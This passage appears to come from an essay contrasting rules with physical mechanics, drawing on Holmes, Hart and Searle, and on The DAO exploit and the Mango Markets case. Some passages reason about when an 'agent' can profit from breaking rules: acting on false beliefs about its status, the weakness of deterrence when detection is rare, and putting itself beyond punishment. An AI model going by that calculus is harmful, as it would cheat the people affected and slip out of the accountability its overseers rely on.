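Lawyers have known a form of this reply since at least 1897, when the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes published *The Path of the Law*. Holmes recommended looking at the law as would a "bad man" who cares only about what will happen to him. He defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Suppose parking costs €3 a day, the fine for not paying is €40, and an inspector catches one driver in 20. The bad man doesn't pay, because fines cost him €2 a day on average.

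This is a fair description of how a rule affects someone who doesn't respect it, but it can't describe everyone. A judge, for example, can't decide a case by predicting their own decision. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that most people treat a red light as a reason to stop, not only as a sign that others will. If everyone were only forecasting everyone else, they would have nothing to base their forecasts on. The reply therefore works for an agent surrounded by people who mostly take rules seriously, and the agent's forecasts have to allow for that.

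Gwern's guards also differ from doors in that they can respond after someone has got in. A guard who lets in a stranger with a false badge may remember the face, ring the office or call the police an hour later. Karlsson's examples have a different problem. In one of them, a man with a delayed flight persuaded the airline's customer service agent to buy him a ticket from a competitor. He got around the normal procedure only because the agent had the authority to spend the airline's money and the competitor honoured the ticket.

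### Rules that create what they govern

The philosopher John Searle distinguished two jobs that rules can do. A *regulative* rule governs an activity that could exist without it. People could drive before anyone told them which side of the road to use. A *constitutive* rule creates the activity it governs. Without the rules of chess, people could push pieces of wood around a board, but nobody could castle or give checkmate. (Suits used "constitutive" for rules that forbid efficient means, while Searle's term is about what the rules bring into existence.)

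Searle's constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain arrangement of pieces counts as checkmate in chess, and some printed paper counts as money in a particular country. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he calls the facts that these rules create *institutional facts*. They exist only while people collectively recognise them, whereas *brute facts*, such as the fact that there is snow near the top of Mount Everest, don't depend on anyone's recognition.

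Searle imagines a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. The wall decays until only a line of stones is left, but the tribe and its neighbours still treat the line as the boundary and don't cross it. The wall was a mechanic because it physically kept people out, but anyone could step over the stones, so the boundary is now a rule.

The grandmaster who is losing the odds match could knock the opponent unconscious and take the prize money, but that wouldn't be checkmate. Rearranging the pieces wouldn't produce checkmate either, because only legal moves can lead to it.

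Property works in a similar way. Someone who breaks into a land registry and replaces the name next to a house changes only the record. The clerks may have a copy, the owner still has the keys, and the neighbours know who lives there. Once they compare what they know, they will correct the entry.

The case is harder if nobody notices that the register was altered. Searle says people need to recognise the general kind of thing, but not each example of it. A banknote that falls through a crack in the floor of the printing works is still money even if nobody ever sees it, while a good forgery isn't money even if every shop accepts it. By the same reasoning, the person who altered the register doesn't own the house, but can perhaps sell it and disappear. For many purposes, an agent only needs people to act as if it had the status, and a false belief is enough for that until someone finds out.

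Force can also lead to real recognition. After 1066, William the Conqueror took most of the land in England from its holders and gave it to his followers, and people came to accept the new titles. But he needed much more than control of the land register. He also needed soldiers, clerks and tenants who went along with the change.

### When the physical result is enough

Whether an agent can ignore recognition depends on its goal:

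| What the agent wants | Is the physical result enough? | What it needs from other people |
|---|---|---|
| To keep warm | Yes | Nothing, if it has fuel |
| To learn what is in a sealed file | Yes | Nothing, once it has read the file |
| To destroy a bridge | Yes | Nothing, except that they don't stop it |
| To spend the money in a bank account | No | A bank that accepts its instructions and a seller who accepts the payment |
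| To sell a house | No | A buyer who believes that the agent can sell it |
| To become chess champion | No | Organisers and players who accept the result |

Karlsson's main example includes goals of both kinds. In 1991, Robert Rodriguez, then 23, shot the action film *El Mariachi* for $7,000. His film teacher had told him that he would fail without a director of photography, but Rodriguez did the camera work himself and screwed 250-watt bulbs into the existing lamps. Having a crew was only a convention, and the camera worked without one. But when an agent sold the film to Columbia in a deal worth $1.8 million, Rodriguez needed the studio to accept that the film was his to sell, and both sides needed a contract that courts would uphold.

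Rules forbid some options, but they also create others. An agent can sell, hire and borrow only because other people uphold the rules that make these activities possible, and an agent with a reputation for breaking those rules may lose access to them. This matters more the longer a plan depends on other people. Building a warehouse requires suppliers, workers and an electricity company to keep cooperating for months, while burning one down may take only an evening without interruption.

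### The DAO

A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers maintain together. On some blockchains, programs called smart contracts hold money and pay it out automatically. Some users believe that "code is law", which DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* explains as the theory that any activity on such software is permissible if it follows the code's logic. This theory goes further than the reply about forecasts, because under it the mechanics are the only rules.

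The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In the spring of 2016, it raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Under its terms, the code took precedence over any explanation of it in words.

The code had a flaw in the way members withdrew their share. In outline:

1. A member asked to withdraw, say, 100 ether.
2. The DAO looked up the member's balance and transferred 100 ether.
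3. Before it reduced the balance to zero, it ran a program that the member had supplied.
4. That program asked to withdraw again. The balance was still 100, so The DAO transferred another 100 ether.

A member who repeated this 30 times would get 3,000 ether for a share of 100. On 17 June 2016, somebody used the flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. Someone claiming to be the attacker soon published an open letter, arguing that the ether was rightfully theirs because the code had allowed the withdrawals. The writer also threatened legal action against anyone who took it back. Nobody has confirmed who wrote the letter, but it is odd to threaten legal action while treating code as the only law.

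The ether had gone into a second fund, whose code prevented anyone from withdrawing it for several weeks. Ethereum's users spent that time arguing about whether to reverse the transfers. Some thought that doing so would defeat the purpose of a ledger that nobody could alter. Most users eventually adopted a *hard fork*, a change to the software that makes the new ledger incompatible with the old one. On 20 July 2016, the new software moved the ether to a contract from which The DAO's investors could reclaim it.

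Within Ethereum, the attacker's balance was as firm as a wall in a video game, and no ordinary transaction could have removed it. But Ethereum existed only because people ran its software, and they could run different software. Most of them did. A minority kept using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the coins. Those coins were worth much less because fewer people wanted them.

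### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a trading platform with its own token, MNGO. Its users could borrow against the value of their positions on the platform, with no other security. In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg borrowed almost everything it held. The law firm WilmerHale outlines the trade in WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025):

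1. Eisenberg opened two accounts and took opposite sides of a bet on the price of MNGO. One account would gain if the price rose, and the other if it fell.
2. He bought large quantities of MNGO on three other platforms, which pushed the price up.
3. He borrowed against the first account, whose position now looked very valuable.
4. He sold MNGO, the price fell, and he borrowed against the second account.

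According to Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up*, the token's price rose from 4 cents to a peak of 91 cents. For every million tokens in the bet, the rise gave Eisenberg's first account a paper gain of $870,000 and his second an equal loss. The two positions canceled out, but he could borrow against the gain without covering the loss. Estimates of how much he borrowed range from just over $100 million to $114 million.

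Four days later, he wrote on Twitter that these were "legal open market actions". Mango's members had no way to take the money back, so they voted on his offer to return $67 million and keep $47 million if they didn't press for criminal charges. His defence was first based on what the software allowed, but when Mango later sued him anyway, his lawyers answered that the agreement had settled the matter. Law360's *Eisenberg v. Mango Labs LLC et al* (2026) lists a further contract suit in Wyoming.

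The members' vote didn't bind prosecutors, who charged him in January 2023. Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial* reports that his lawyers argued at trial that Mango Markets had allowed the trades, so he hadn't broken the law. In April 2024, the jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Convicted For $110 Million Cryptocurrency Scheme* calls the case the first of its kind involving cryptocurrency.

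In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had tried the case in the wrong place. Eisenberg hadn't been in New York, and it wasn't enough that a Mango user and a company that supplied one of the other platforms were there. The judge acquitted him of wire fraud because prosecutors hadn't shown that he told Mango anything false. Mango had no terms of service, no ban on manipulation and no formal requirement to repay, and it had measured the market price of the collateral itself.

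People who believe that code is law treated this as a victory, but the judge also found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price. WilmerHale points out that the ruling shows the limits of his argument. Mango's software could help determine what its users had promised one another, but it couldn't make price manipulation on three other platforms lawful.

According to available reports, the case is still open. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department had to decide whether to retry the two vacated charges. On 22 December 2025, prosecutors filed a brief in their appeal against the wire fraud acquittal. By then, Eisenberg was in prison for a separate offence involving child sexual abuse material that investigators had found when they arrested him.

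### Asking what people meant

The DAO's program compared each request with a stored balance, and Mango's program compared each loan with a market price. Neither program could determine whether the balance was out of date or why the price had risen so quickly. The arguments afterwards were almost entirely about questions like these.

Much of the Mango appeal is about the word "borrow". The judge thought the button could just as well have been labelled "access collateral". Prosecutors answer that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They add that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum level until they repaid the loan. They also compare Mango's software with the programs banks use to approve loans, and note that people could pause the platform, as they did after Eisenberg's trade. Even the ruling in Eisenberg's favour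 therefore depended on how people would understand "borrow", which running the code again wouldn't settle.

Judges have less freedom than this may suggest. Subramanian accepted that the price had been manipulated but still couldn't uphold a conviction from the wrong district. Communities have more freedom, since Ethereum's users could change the ledger without finding that anyone had broken a law. But when a fault in a popular program called the Parity wallet locked up more than 500,000 ether in 2017, they didn't change the ledger to release it.

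This makes the forecast in the original reply much harder than predicting a program. A player who knows the code of *Super Mario World* can work out what a shell at position 152 will do. Someone planning a trade like Eisenberg's in 2022 would have had to predict a vote, a jury, a judge and an appeals court, and at least two of them disagreed. WilmerHale describes two other convictions that an appeals court overturned in 2025. One was of a manager who bought digital collectibles before his marketplace featured them on its homepage, and a judge who dissented in part would have upheld it.

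Each court decision also changes predictions about the next one. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports on a hearing for two brothers accused of tricking automated traders on a blockchain. The brothers' lawyers cited Eisenberg's acquittal and argued that the bait transactions contained no promise.

### When the remedy comes too late

Courts and communities mostly act after the event, which works only if they find out what happened. Suppose a thief can take €1 million, and a court that catches the thief takes the money back and adds a fine. If the chance of getting caught is one in two, any fine above €1 million makes the theft lose money on average. If the chance is one in ten, the fine has to be more than €9 million, which few thieves could pay. If nobody can tell that a theft took place, no fine is large enough. Deterrence also depends on what the agent cares about, because neither fines nor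 prison will deter an agent that owns nothing and doesn't mind prison.

Enforcement can also be too slow. Mango's operators could pause the platform, but Eisenberg had already taken nearly all its assets. The jury convicted him 18 months after the trade, and the judge overturned the verdict 13 months after that. A penalty that slow can still deter someone who expects to have something to lose in three years, but it does little to stop an agent that will have finished with the money by then or can use it to make itself harder to punish.

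Some results can't be reversed. Blizzard could ban *Overwatch* players after a match because it still controlled their accounts, and Ethereum's users could restore the ether because it was an entry in a ledger they maintained. But nobody can undo a fire or a witness's death. Courts can't always reverse the effects of their own mistakes either. Mark Johnson, a former head of currency trading at a large bank, had already served a two-year prison sentence for wire fraud when an appeals court overturned his conviction.

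For acts like these, people need to prevent the harm with a lock, a second signature or a delay. The DAO had such a delay, although its designers hadn't added it to stop thieves. If the second fund had let the attacker withdraw the ether immediately, the attacker could have sold it to strangers before anyone agreed on a fork. Reversing the ledger would then have taken the ether from the buyers.
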